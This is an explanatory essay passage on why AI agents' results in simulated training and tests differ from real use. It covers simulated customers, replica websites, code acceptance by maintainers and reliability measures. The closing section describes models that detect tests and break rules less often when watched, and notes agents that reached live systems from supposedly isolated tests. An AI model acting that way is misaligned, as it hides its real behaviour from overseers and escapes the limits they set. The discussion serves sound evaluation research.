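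The language model is the controller. Suppose it has to move an airline customer to a later flight. It receives the conversation so far, the airline's rules and a list of tools, then writes either a message to the customer or a tool call. The environment returns a reply, and the cycle repeats until the conversation ends. A program then compares the airline's database with the correct result and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

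A common training method runs the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

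### Imitation workplaces

Live websites are poor places to train agents. According to *Weblica* (2026), timeouts and sites that detect and block automated visitors make training unstable and results hard to reproduce. An agent learning by trial and error could also place real orders. *Weblica* instead records the traffic from real browsing sessions and replays it offline. The recordings cover only actions taken during those sessions, so a coding agent also writes new working websites. *MintAct* (2026) used thousands of these invented sites to create 10,000 training tasks.

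Developers can also copy a particular site. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) gives a coding agent screenshots of the original and has it build a working version that developers can reset after each attempt. The copy keeps the site's main functions but is not identical, because screenshots do not show everything, such as how the site handles an expired bank card.

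Skills learned in such copies carry over to live sites to some extent. *Fara-1.5* (2026) trained a model on runs from replicas of four websites, including Apple's and GitHub's, and found that it did better on the live sites than a model trained only on other material. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training data rather than from the accuracy of the replicas. *WebHarbor* (2026) trained a small agent with reinforcement learning on 153 web environments with 3,518 tasks, and the agent became competitive with leading open-source agents on live sites. These results show that training on copies is useful, but not that an agent's success rate on a copy predicts its success rate on the original.

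For programming agents, developers usually start with a bug that people have already fixed. They restore the project to its state before the fix, ask the agent to fix the bug and run automatic tests on the result. For customer service agents, a second language model plays the customer, following written instructions about who the customer is and what they want. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that this simulated customer can change the task without changing the reward, by giving away information too early, inventing facts or ending the conversation too soon.

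### How the parts correspond to robotics

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the gap between an agent's results in testing and in real use as a version of the sim-to-real gap in robotics. It traces the gap to four parts of the training cycle: observations, actions, dynamics and reward.

| Part | Mismatch in robotics | Mismatch for a software agent | How to test for it |
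|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Sensor noise, hidden objects | Typing errors, other languages, badly transcribed speech | Reword the request without changing its meaning |
| Actions | Delayed or imprecise motors | Many similar tools, some with misleading descriptions | Add redundant tools |
| Dynamics | Wrong friction or mass | Requests that time out or return half an answer | Make some tool calls fail |
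| Reward | A score that omits part of the real goal | A score that ignores cost and delay | Give some tools hidden fees |

Liu and colleagues' main example concerns observations. Customers write in many languages, but the tools often accept only English values. An agent may understand a request in Chinese, pick the right tool and then fill in a Chinese word where the program expects an English one. They report error rates from an earlier study of five models. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, even though Igbo, a Nigerian language, has far less written material to learn from, so poor understanding of the language is probably not the main cause of the errors.

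Liu and colleagues recommend remedies from robotics such as domain randomisation, which for software agents would mean training on requests with varied wording, languages and faults. Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not test how well these remedies work for agents.

The comparison with robotics is weakest for dynamics. No simulator reproduces a road's friction exactly, but a programming environment can contain the same code, libraries and operating system as a developer's machine, so most commands give the same result in both. Engineers can also easily add realistic faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 20%, and most models did nearly as well as without the faults. The researchers caution that they tested only some of the disruptions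 that agents face in real use.

People and goals are much harder to simulate. An engineer can measure a tyre's grip with a braking test, but has no similar test for how a customer will word a problem or when they will lose patience. A program can more easily check whether code passes its tests than whether the project's maintainers would want it.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a large set of paired trials on τ-bench, a widely used collection of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Three groups, 451 people in all, each worked through the same 165 tasks, playing the customer from written instructions. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then replaced the people with 31 language models.

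The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better with customers simulated by most general-purpose models, and its success rate reached 77.8% with some of them.

This may be because simulated customers write differently from people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the models simulating customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that they wanted to return something. An agent trained with such customers gets little practice at asking for missing details or dealing with someone who is annoyed.

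The automatic reward often differed from customers' judgments. Customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Combined with the 63.6% success rate, these figures imply that the reward matched the customer's judgment in only about 53% of conversations, although by either measure about two-thirds of conversations succeeded. Customers can be wrong, since they may leave happy without knowing that the agent booked the wrong flight. Some of the answer keys are also wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

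In another study, simulated customers did not always make the task easier. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed every time, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants, the average was only 4.8 points lower, at 45.2%, but the gap at each level of difficulty averaged 15.1 points.

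On tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, which it had completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Chance explains part of the first result, because an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. The gap on the moderately difficult tasks is dangerous because the simulation made the agent look better than it was.

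The results also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. Using a different model to play the customer could also change the agent's success rate by almost 9 percentage points, more than many reported differences between agents.

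Better simulated customers may help. *MIMESIS* (2026) points out that ordinary conversation records show what people said but not why, so it trains its simulated customers partly on people's own explanations of their messages. But Zhou and colleagues found that four models built to imitate people did not close the gap. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that researchers mostly use other language models to judge the realism of simulated users, so an apparent improvement may show only that two models agree. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a subset of the same tasks. The correction for paired trials described earlier would turn those results into an estimate of the real success rate.

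### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A software project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change (add it to the main version of the code). METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether maintainers would merge changes that pass automatic tests. The changes were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems in open-source projects.

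Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 changes written by people that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, became 50%.

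Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a rate of 68% from 47 changes has a margin of error of about 13 points.

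METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later ones may do better. Test scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model at each date.

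Good work can also fail tests. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects may be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found that a valid fix had failed the tests on only one of them.

Acceptance is a better measure than passing tests, but accepted code can still be faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 changes written by agents after projects had merged them. Their odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. Little at the time of merging distinguished the changes that would need fixes from the rest. Agents and people may have done different kinds of work, so the figure does not isolate the quality of the agents' code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that agents had written to make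 programs faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. For 17 of the 28 changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was not evidence that the change worked.

### Why average success is a poor measure of reliability

An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs completes eight in a row only 43% of the time, because 0.9⁸ is 0.43. A company that uses it eight times a day would have at least one failure on most days.

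The average also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. Suppose two agents both average 90% across ten tasks. The first always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth, while the second succeeds 90% of the time on every task. If a company picks a task at random and runs it eight times, the first agent has a 90% chance of getting all eight right and the second has a 43% chance. The first agent is also easier to use safely, because the company can have a person do the task it always fails.

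Researchers use two measures to distinguish such cases. For a task with c successes in n runs, they are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first estimates the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second the chance that all of them do. With four successes in five runs, pass@3 is 100% and pass^3 is 40%. A high pass@k is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep the best one. An agent that issues refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k.

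An agent can solve many more tasks at least once than it solves every time. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test based on Chinese chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of runs. It solved 38.7% of the positions at least once in three attempts but only 5.9% all three times. *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions, found two models that each solved 49.0% of one group of tasks at least once. One solved 25.5% of those tasks all three times, and the other solved 31.3%.

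*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency procedures in a simulated aircraft cockpit. Two models had almost the same average success rate, 58.9% and 59.4%, but the first completed 50.7% of the tasks in all three runs and the second 42.5%. Across all models, 30.6% of model-task pairs had both successful and failed runs. When a run failed because of a missed step, most models had usually performed that step in another run of the same task.

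Three successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable on a single task. An agent with an 80% success rate passes three times in a row 51% of the time. At 95% confidence, five successes in five runs rule out only failure rates above 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

### Whether consistency has kept up

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability had improved as quickly as average success. They compared 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times, on the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. For models that allow it, the researchers turned off random word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware.

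Average success rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall reliability score combined consistency, resistance to faults and rewording, and how well a model's stated confidence matched its results. Confidence estimates improved noticeably, but consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

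Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if every run fails. A model that improves from no successes to three therefore drops from 1 to 0.04, although any user would prefer it. Some of the slow progress comes from this property of the measure, since newer models now sometimes solve tasks that older ones always failed. Resistance to faults was also close to its maximum for most models, which left that part of the overall score little room to rise.

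*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, find the causes of system failures, with three attempts at each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved in only some attempts fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so the stronger model's main advantage on this task was consistency.

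*ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests some of the newest models on reconstructing circuits by experimenting on their pins. GPT-6 Astra passed 28% to 39% of the 18 tasks in both of two runs, depending on how much help it had, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33%. Scores for the same task differed between the two runs by an average of 7 to 16 points. Two weaker models had smaller differences, but only because they scored close to zero each time. Consistency can therefore improve quickly on some well-defined tasks, but a higher average score is not enough to show that it has improved.

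### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it identifies as tests and 10% of other runs, and that it identifies nine out of ten tests. Its failure rate in testing will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. In real use, the rate will be 10% if the model never mistakes the work for a test.

Developers can monitor agents in normal operation and compare their behaviour with how they act in tests, as Ofria did with his self-copying programs. They can also make tests harder to recognise by using real requests, since a customer who is always polite and has every detail ready may reveal that it is a test.

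Testers also need to check the boundary of the simulator, because in 2026 agents in supposedly isolated tests reached live systems.
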